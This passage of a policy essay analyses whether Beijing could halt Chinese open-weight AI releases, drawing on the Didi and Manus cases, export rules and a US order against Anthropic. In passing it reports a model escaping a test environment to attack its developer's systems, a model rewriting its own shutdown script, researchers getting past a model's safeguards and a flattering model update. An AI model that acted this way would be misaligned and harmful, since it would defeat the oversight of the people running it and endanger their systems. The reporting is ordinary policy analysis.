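Meta said on the day of the order that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". By 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). HongShan, ZhenFund and Tencent, which had invested in Manus before the sale, planned to buy it back for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In August Caixin reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought it back (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). By September Manus was independent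 again under its founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

Most of the people and companies involved had something to lose in China, even though Beijing had no authority over Meta's servers or Manus's office in Singapore. Meta earned more than $18 billion from customers based in China in 2024. Tencent and HongShan do much of their business there, and officials could reach the two executives directly. These ties probably made an explicit threat unnecessary, and the NDRC never said what it would do if the parties refused.

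Meta seems to have recovered roughly what it paid for Manus, although neither the purchase price nor the sale price is official. It also lost a fast-growing business. Manus's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million to about $500 million since Meta bought it, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It was also reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could bring it back under the ordinary rules for Chinese companies. Manus survived complying with the order, but its early investors had to put money back into a company they had already sold.

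### The June 2026 investment rules

The authorities issued their new rules on overseas deals while Meta was still separating from Manus. AI-RADAR's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Complicate AI Acquisitions* says the rules make the approach used against Manus permanent, though it doesn't quote the provisions. Making that approach permanent would fit what the CAC did after the Didi case.

The Straits Times, citing unnamed people, reported that officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Together with the June rules, these investigations make it riskier for a start-up to move abroad before looking for a foreign buyer. Officials have more ways to object when a company first moves its technology, while many of its engineers are still in China. A founder who wanted to keep publishing weights after a halt would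 face the same problem.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese AI developers of sending their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. According to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the CAC then summoned all seven and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Stan (2026) repeated this account in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* but could not independently verify it, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

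Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. The CAC focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to Jing Yang, a reporter at The Information. Regulators questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty by 22 September.

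The case suggests that officials could deliver an order quickly. If The Information is right, the CAC took no more than twelve days to summon Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The case doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would obey an order that would hurt them, because there is no sign that the CAC has given them one.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both published new weights in the following two months. An open investigation would have given officials a good opportunity to ask the companies to stop, so the officials probably did not want to.

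### From these cases to a halt

Didi gave up its New York listing, and Meta gave up Manus after it had already bought the company. Manus had moved abroad and most of its staff had left China, but this did not protect it. Keeping one model's weights private would usually be a much smaller sacrifice. On this evidence, a Chinese company that received a clear order not to publish its next model would very probably obey.

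The earlier orders to ByteDance, Didi and Manus were narrower than a general halt, which would apply to many companies and every new model they made. The orders concerned one sale, one company's apps and one acquisition, and they served Beijing's stated aim of keeping important technology or data under Chinese control. A general halt would also conflict with Beijing's declared support for open source.

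The number of companies probably matters least. There are only a few leading developers, and the CAC could reportedly summon seven of them in less than two weeks. A company may also find it easier to obey if its Chinese competitors have to stop too. Smaller developers would be harder to watch, but Beijing would need to cover them all only if it banned all open releases.

The length of a halt matters more. ByteDance's licence requirement lasted for years, but officials had only one possible sale to watch. Under a lasting halt, companies would keep bringing out new models and have time to look for exceptions, as they did when they rented Nvidia chips abroad. Requiring approval before each release would be the easiest form of halt to maintain, because officials could enforce a long policy through a series of single decisions like the one on Manus.

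A general order against open-source releases would conflict with declared policy, and this conflict affects Beijing more than the companies. A developer could quote officials' praise of open source when asking for an exception, and a ministry that likes open models might take its side. The conflict makes a general order less likely and easier to soften, but it would not help a company much once the ministries had agreed.

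These famous disputes are also a poor guide to how often companies obey, because the public may never hear about a company that drops a plan after one phone call or successfully evades an order. They do show what can happen to companies that disobey.

The most important difference is that officials can't reverse an open release. The CAC could punish Didi after it listed, and the NDRC could undo the sale of Manus four months after Meta announced it. If Moonshot ignored an informal request and posted its weights on Hugging Face, officials could ruin the company but couldn't get the model back. Late compliance, which satisfied Beijing in both earlier cases, would be useless here. Officials would have to learn about the release and make their objection clear before the upload, which they failed to do with Didi before it listed.

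## Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Officials had time to stop the release of Kimi K3's weights but did not. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). By then, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was already talking to other AI companies about limiting foreign access to their best models.

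What happened to Didi and Manus suggests that Beijing could stop releases like this, at least for a single model from a well-known company. The releases therefore mostly show that it has not wanted to.

### What the state gains

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. Cheung and Wang report that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than of any other model family there, and that Singapore's national AI programme had built a model on Qwen. Download and variant counts overstate real use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and many variants have hardly any users. But the counts show which models developers start from. Webster expects some people who build on Qwen to buy Chinese cloud services later.

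The free models also put pressure on American prices. Webster notes that American AI companies keep even their older models closed, so a business that wants to run a cheap model on its own machines usually uses a Chinese one. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, said on its podcast in July that Chinese firms were the only viable suppliers in this part of the market. Schaefer thinks a permanent export ban would waste the most momentum China has ever had in selling its technology abroad.

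Open releases also help with the chip shortage. A company that serves every user itself uses chips that could otherwise train its next model, while people who download the weights run the model on their own hardware. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to an account on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite. They put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents.

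Open releases also bring Beijing prestige. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which Beijing offers developing countries help with AI. Free models make that offer much more attractive. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will also accept Chinese technical standards, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

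Beijing would keep some of the benefits of open releases even if models could be downloaded only in China. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces could still use the weights to run a model offline on secret data, and Huawei could still tune its chips to it. But Beijing would lose the foreign users, the pressure on American prices and most of the prestige.

### Why the companies publish

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that government support had helped Chinese open models substantially but was not the only reason for their success. According to Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and the company changed its mind after seeing how famous R1 made DeepSeek. Li also said that American customers don't accept an API from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter that market.

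Liang has presented openness more as a principle. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves, he said that DeepSeek would not go closed and that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 repeats the commitment and argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour. But the policy also lets DeepSeek decide model by model, so the company could keep its best model closed and still say that it was following the policy.

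Other companies are more divided. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open releases while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. It cites conversations with technicians in May. Moonshot has since partly resolved this by seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that run its models. Alibaba copied this approach with Qwen3.8, Webster says.

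If Beijing ordered a halt to open releases, these companies would probably lobby against it, and Liang might lobby hardest. They are much less likely to defy the order openly, because open releases bring a company fame and goodwill at home, and it would lose the goodwill by publishing against officials' wishes. Some staff at Moonshot might even be relieved by a halt.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

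Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the speech as his most detailed discussion of AI so far. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), the first of his four points includes a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "secure and controllable".

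The first point is weaker than a promise to keep Chinese models open, though some newspapers and commentators read it that way. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed, and notes that Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained almost the same line. The Chinese slogan Xi used, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip designs in March 2026, according to The Strategist. Beijing could therefore block the release of every frontier model's weights and still claim to encourage open source.

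The second point is equally open to interpretation. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" meant something like state control over technology, and that officials now also use it to mean human control over AI and the safety of industrial systems. Xi also called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the specialist Rebecca Arcesati says this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But she could not tell whether the reported talks on export limits came from worries about unsafe AI or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how.

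Xi also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change. Sheehan reads it as a hint that the current plan could change with the technology, while admitting this may be reading too much into it. That reading fits Xi's tone that month. On 8 July he had told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

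Xi has criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a remark Sheehan reads as aimed at the United States. If Beijing later cited national security to stop open releases and keep Chinese models from foreigners, the decision would be awkward to defend, because Washington would quote Xi's remark in response.

### Webster's view that the balance is undecided

Webster concludes from the speech that the government wants both open models and security, and has not decided how to balance the two. He expects officials to restrict releases only when a risk they can't reduce in other ways outweighs the economic and reputational gains.

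He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open releases. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to post on any platform with a large audience, so officials could probably trace an organiser who used AI to reach a crowd. Developers also build some political censorship into the weights. The most capable models can need very expensive hardware, but this is the weakest of the three reasons, since small models run on a laptop and write good leaflets. Dissidents would still have to distribute those leaflets through channels that Beijing controls.

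Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. Criminals or hostile states could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and an attack elsewhere could damage China's reputation. He still thinks the threshold may be higher than foreigners expect. Chinese networks were already vulnerable to American spies, who have better models. A new open model makes the danger much worse only if some attacker has the skill, computing power and motive and needs only a better model, and officials might not be able to name such an attacker.

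Webster also questions the habit of asking why Beijing hasn't acted. People who ask this assume that officials see open weights as a threat, as many outsiders do, but officials may not.

### Warning or boundary

Two months after Webster's article, MOFCOM proposed its export rules for AI. Catherine Thorbecke read the proposal as a warning in the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). According to the column's summary, Beijing wasn't shutting off the outflow but was "making clear that it can".

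The official account is much milder. A MOFCOM spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, Global Times reported. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, said the catalogue was meant to draw boundaries. It pointed out that MOFCOM had said more about what the rules don't control than about what they do. It also said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (translated in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

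Both accounts can be right. A ministry that sets a limit can change it later, and Yuyuan Tantian's own article says the new system will let regulators identify and cut off transfers that might endanger national security. This supports Thorbecke's view of what Beijing is able to do. The official account has better evidence on Beijing's intentions, because the draft offers automatic licences for open releases and the government processed DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations within a week, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to frighten foreign users.

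Yuyuan Tantian also defended open models on safety grounds. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so once the weights are public, many more researchers and governments can look for dangers. Officials who oppose halting open releases could use that argument in a dispute with the security agencies.

### Where the agencies differ

Sheehan expects officials to use Xi's speech in regulatory fights. Supporters of open models can cite its first point, and a ministry that wants tighter controls can just as easily cite its second.

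The foreign ministry would probably lose the most from a halt to open releases. It handles the international side of the Shanghai conference, where Beijing presents itself as the open alternative to Washington. The city of Shanghai runs the event and hosts the new cooperation organisation. The CAC has its own, older conference on internet policy, and Sheehan thinks this rivalry affects how ministries engage with the Shanghai conference.

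The CAC and the NDRC each have reasons to allow open releases and reasons to restrict them. On 21 August the CAC published a plan to help internet and AI companies compete abroad, with legal advice centres and early warnings about foreign trade restrictions. The same day, the NDRC proposed tighter reporting rules for overseas investment, partly to stop companies from moving technology out of China, according to Trivium China. But the NDRC also wrote the action plan that promises AI help to developing countries.

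MOFCOM is the agency most likely to push for controls, since it led the talks with companies and would issue the licences, but it also has a mandate to promote exports. These positions are inferences from the agencies' jobs and published plans, and the actual arguments inside the government may be quite different.

### A jump in hacking ability

A dangerous improvement in models' hacking ability is the trigger most likely to occur soon. In August Webster cited an American and British government analysis that found top Chinese models significantly worse than the best American ones at offensive hacking. Less than four months later, MiniMax said that its M4 had broken published encryption methods with no previously known breaks. M4 had also combined several software flaws to escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems, according to the Global Times report *Chinese AI firms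 strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax has restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

MiniMax has promised to publish M4's weights, so the model is a good test of Webster's argument. If the weights come out roughly on time, officials probably consider the remaining risk acceptable. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was a safety problem or a private order from officials.

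This trigger would make Beijing more likely to require approval before each release, with security tests as a condition. It might then ban releases above a capability threshold if companies could not remove the dangerous abilities. The CAC would have good reason to push for these controls, since cybersecurity is part of its job, and MOFCOM could refuse the licence. The industry ministry might resist on behalf of companies that use open models for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

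Schaefer guessed in July that Beijing would settle for a delay: customers could use a new model online at once but could download it only after a security assessment or licence. Companies are already moving towards such delays voluntarily, and Global Times has praised MiniMax and DeepSeek for doing so. As long as companies choose to wait, officials have less reason to require it.

### A Chinese lead worth guarding

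A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because only the United States has the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and it already has stronger models. That argument would no longer hold if Chinese models became stronger than American ones.

Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on one popular leaderboard for coding websites, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That doesn't show that Chinese models lead overall. In August, Webster estimated that the leading Chinese open models were about six months behind. China has so little computing power that it will struggle to get ahead and stay there.

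If Beijing did restrict open releases, the most natural order would be to limit the few best models to release inside China. Chinese companies could still use the weights, but foreign competitors could not. MOFCOM and the NDRC would probably push for this. Cui Fan, a trade professor, already defends the export catalogue as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. The foreign ministry would resist, but it could still offer developing countries last year's models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in People's Daily in 2025 that open and closed models were the industry's "two legs", so at least one industry leader already has an argument for such a split.

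### An incident traced to a Chinese model

Schaefer thinks China's extremely risk-averse regulators worry that nobody can recall an open model after something goes wrong. If attackers used a Chinese model to shut down a foreign hospital network, Beijing could face years of blame, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid.

Chinese experts have told Webster that new dangers will probably appear first in America, where the models are more advanced. Webster suggests that officials may therefore believe they would have time to block upcoming releases. That belief is reasonable for dangers that come from a model's abilities alone, but less so for those that come from free access. Chinese models are now the most downloaded open models, so the first disaster caused by free access could easily involve one.

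Free access also removes some safeguards, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to use the provider's filters. In tests by the safety group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

After a serious incident, officials would probably stop all advanced releases by phone within days and write the rules afterwards. The foreign ministry might support a halt, because the openness it had been advertising would have become an embarrassment. The science ministry and the cities that fund AI companies would be more likely to argue for a short pause. Webster reports that Vinh Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects a major incident could end the most advanced open releases while less advanced ones continue.

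A biological incident, or even a convincing laboratory demonstration, might lead to a narrower rule. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a list of models that companies must not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Webster points out that officials could also choose milder measures, such as making companies remove dangerous material from the training data.

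### A bargain with Washington

The Trump administration has considered putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate against any sanctions. By mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese open-model company over claims that it had copied American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The two governments could in theory settle the dispute by agreeing that Beijing will hold back the weights of the most powerful Chinese models.

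It is hard to see what Washington could offer in return. The best American models are already closed, so it has no similar concession to make. It could offer more Nvidia chips, but Beijing has been rationing the ones it can already buy. Dropping the threat of sanctions would be a smaller concession, and one that American companies want anyway. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

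A ban on open releases above an agreed threshold would suit a deal with Washington, because each side could check Hugging Face for violations and Beijing could lift the ban if Washington broke the agreement. MOFCOM and the foreign ministry would want credit for the deal, but the NDRC and the industry ministry would have to explain to Chinese companies why they should give up foreign users to protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

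Beijing could also threaten to halt open releases to win concessions, as it has with rare earth exports, but a halt would be harder to target. A rare earth licence can name one customer, so officials can punish an American buyer and spare a Singaporean one. If Moonshot doesn't upload its next model, nobody can download it, including users in the 29 countries that have just joined Beijing's new organisation.

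## What an order could not reach or guarantee

A halt on releases ordered by Beijing would apply only to models not yet published. Even if every leading Chinese developer obeyed, people abroad could still run existing models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Beijing presented the halt as a promise to other governments, they would have to decide how far to trust it, since officials who can stop releases with a phone call could restart them just as easily.

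### Models already published

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and within days everyone was back on the older version. OpenAI could not have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model.

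Beijing could not even list the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers can't see who is running their open models or trace misuse back to a user, so Moonshot has no list of those users to give officials. Officials could make Alibaba delete models from ModelScope and tell Chinese cloud companies to stop hosting them, but they have no such power over Hugging Face. The companies also can't simply cancel users' rights. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and modify the model.

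A halt would therefore freeze the best public Chinese model at its current level. Webster estimated in August that the leading Chinese open models were about six months behind the frontier. After a year-long halt they would be about eighteen months behind, if the frontier kept moving at the same pace and nobody improved the old models. The real gap would probably be smaller, because people would improve the old models and developers in other countries would publish new ones.

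Older models would become less dangerous as they fell behind newer ones, but only in some cases. Defenders with newer models could find and fix software flaws before attackers with older ones exploited them. But a model that can break into a badly maintained hospital network could still do so a year later if the hospital had not updated its software.

A ban on all open releases could also make the existing models harder to fix. A company can correct a dangerous flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but the developer of an open model has to publish corrected weights and hope that people switch to them. Corrected weights are a new release, so the ban would block them unless officials made an exception. Meanwhile, anyone could still remove the safeguards from the old weights, as people have already done with thousands of open models.

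### Knowing before the upload

An open release is public immediately, so officials could easily punish Moonshot for breaking an order, but by then other people would have copied the files.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. For Beijing, the best one is the period between the end of training and the upload. Registration with MOFCOM helps, as does the companies' habit of selling access to a model for some weeks before publishing it. But if a company trained a model in secret, then announced and published it on the same day, officials could only respond afterwards.

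### Ways round an order

**Staying under a threshold** would be the most common response, because it is legal. MOFCOM's draft sets one limit at 2 trillion parameters. A company with a 3-trillion-parameter model could keep it closed, use its answers to train a 1.9-trillion-parameter model, and publish the smaller one. Officials could check the model's size from the published files, but they would have to rely on the company's records to learn how much computing power the training took. They could not easily punish a company for following the rule. The main deterrent is that they might change the rule, or call the company to say that the smaller model was also too capable to publish.

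**Releasing through a foreign affiliate** is riskier. If engineers in Hangzhou train a model and send it to a Singapore subsidiary, the transfer is an export, so the company has broken the rules before anyone abroad publishes the model. The law is less clear if the engineers train the model on rented chips in Malaysia, because the finished weights may never have been in China. MOFCOM could still argue that the company exported the training methods.

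A well-known company would almost certainly be caught, because users would want to know who made such a good model and would compare it with the company's other work. Its founders, staff and Chinese revenue would still be within officials' reach, as they were when Manus moved to Singapore. This route is realistic mainly for a founder who has already left with a team and does not plan to return.

**A leak** takes one person with access. At four bits per parameter, a compressed format that many developers use, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up

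3 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes,

which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over three hours. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

A leaked flagship model would be obvious, but finding the leaker could be hard if hundreds of people had access. Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by limiting access and watching for large transfers. Severe punishment would deter most staff, and officials reportedly discussed treating leaks as a national security offence. Leaks would be rare if only a few engineers at each company could copy the weights, but much more likely if the order allowed release inside China.

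A founder might also arrange a leak and blame an unknown employee. Investigators would suspect this immediately, and the founder would risk prison for a release the company could not take credit for.

**Small firms** are the hardest to watch, but they matter least to a ban on the most advanced models. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, and the NDRC already approves purchases of Nvidia's H200, so officials could find most serious developers by tracking chips. They might still miss a company like DeepSeek in its early years, which bought many of its chips before Washington or Beijing restricted them.

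Small firms would be a much bigger problem for officials under a ban on all open releases. A student can adapt an old Qwen model on rented hardware and upload the result under a false name. Officials could punish a few people as a warning, but they could not check every new file on Hugging Face. Most of those files would not let an attacker do anything new.

### Local officials

Local commerce departments process technology export licences. If the automatic licences for open releases disappeared, DeepSeek would probably apply to officials in Zhejiang, where Alibaba also has its headquarters. Those officials would have good reasons to help both companies, which bring the province jobs, tax revenue and prestige.

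Local favouritism would matter most where the rules leave room for judgement. An official could accept a company's claim that its new model ranks eleventh in the world instead of tenth, or that an upgrade contains no new technology. *Policy Making in China*, a 1988 book by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, showed how policies change as ministries and provinces bargain over them. Local officials would have much to bargain over in an order to "strictly review" advanced models.

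Local officials would have much less room for favouritism with a famous model. MOFCOM could see the release and ask who had approved it, and the party decides local officials' promotions. Wrongly allowing a dangerous release could end an official's career, while delaying a harmless one would mostly annoy a company. In a tense period, local officials might therefore be stricter than Beijing wanted. Favouritism is more likely to help an obscure local start-up than DeepSeek.

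### Power and commitment

If Beijing told Washington and other governments that Chinese companies would stop publishing the weights of their most advanced models, the companies would probably stop, because Beijing has power over them. Whether they later resumed would depend on whether Beijing had made a credible commitment, one that others could expect it to keep even after it would prefer not to.

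Officials could stop a release quickly because they need no legislative vote or judge's permission. For the same reasons, they could let releases resume the following month. No Chinese court is likely to hold them to a promise to keep releases stopped. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then head of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. The national legislature meets in full once a year and does not overrule the party leadership.

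The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast made the classic case for legal limits in their 1989 paper *Constitutions and Commitment*. English kings had often failed to repay loans, so lenders were wary of them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without Parliament, where many potential lenders had influence. Government debt rose more than tenfold in nine years because lenders now expected repayment. On this view, Beijing's promise would be weak because nobody in China could hold the leadership to it.

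Other scholars think governments can make believable promises without such limits. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to foreign governments, which creditors could rarely take to court. Investors charged untested borrowers more and gave better terms to those that kept paying in hard times, so governments had a reason to repay. In a 2008 article, *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Jessica Weeks argued that other members of the elite can remove some authoritarian leaders for backing down from public threats. Her argument could apply to promises too, though it has probably fit China less well since Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

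Reputation would enforce a promise about open releases fairly well, because other governments could see a violation the day it happened, and Washington could restore within days any sanctions it had dropped in return. A lender that cuts off a government after one missed payment loses only that payment. But if Beijing allowed a single release of a very dangerous model, no later punishment would get the weights back, so reputation protects better against small violations than against the most serious one.

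Beijing would have a stronger reason to keep its promise if it wanted the halt anyway. Officials who feared that terrorists might use open models to make biological weapons would maintain the halt without pressure from Washington. If Beijing had agreed only in exchange for chips, it would reconsider whenever the supply was in doubt.

China's promise on fentanyl is a useful precedent because it also required Beijing to restrain Chinese companies for another country's benefit. Xi told Trump in December 2018 that China would control fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and the rule took effect the following May. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese traders began selling the ingredients to Mexican drug gangs instead. In August 2022 Beijing suspended its anti-drug talks with Washington because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed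 after Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

The published rule on fentanyl stayed in force throughout that quarrel, while the cooperation that depended on officials' goodwill stopped overnight. A halt written into the export catalogue would probably also last longer than one officials arranged by phone. MOFCOM could still lift it, but a public revision would give other governments some warning.

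### The American order of June 2026

Washington has already ordered an American company to restrict access to its AI models, as many people imagine Beijing doing to a Chinese one. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours, the company had switched the models off for everyone.

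The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts and calls the technical facts contested.

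Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order took Fable away from its users while the same abilities remained available elsewhere. A Chinese halt would have the same problem whenever a foreign developer had published an equally good model.

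The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters are common in the chip trade but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

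Its legal basis was also uncertain. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. MOFCOM's draft is narrower here because it lets foreigners keep using restricted models through an API.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos returned at first only to selected American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances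 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Whether only party-states can command AI firms

The Anthropic case shows that a government doesn't have to be a party-state to command a leading AI company. Washington owned no shares in Anthropic and had no party committee there, yet the company obeyed an order the day it arrived, despite publicly opposing it. Washington also uses informal requests. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly about the process.

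Beijing has more ways than Washington to press a company privately, and it can make life much harder for a founder and the founder's family. But it has not publicly ordered any company to withdraw a leading model. The clearest example of a government doing so is American, and it is hard to generalize from that one case, especially since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. An order to every American developer at once might meet more resistance.

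The two countries differ more in how openly companies can object. Anthropic published its objections the same day, Bloomberg published the government's letter four days later, and by 23 June someone had sued over the order. DeepSeek is very unlikely to post a statement calling a MOFCOM order a misunderstanding. This openness may have helped Anthropic, but the controls ended through negotiation rather than through a judge or Congress. Rozenshtein had expected both sides to want a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI.

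American law could make a promise more durable than Beijing's, because Congress can pass a statute that courts enforce. In June no such statute covered advanced models, so officials could impose and lift the controls as they chose. Even a statute is no guarantee, since Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce the TikTok law, which left ByteDance in control for a year after the deadline. If Washington promised other countries that American companies would hold back a certain kind of model, those countries would have reason to ask for more than a letter from the Commerce Department.

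If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, Washington's order would have come too late, because three days is long enough for people around the world to copy them. Beijing could switch off Qwen4-Max, which is closed, as completely as Washington switched off Fable.

The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American contractor Palantir recommended open models to customers who wanted to control their own AI, according to Lawfare. A company that downloads an open Chinese model gets a copy that neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off, but it still depends on Beijing's permission for the next version.
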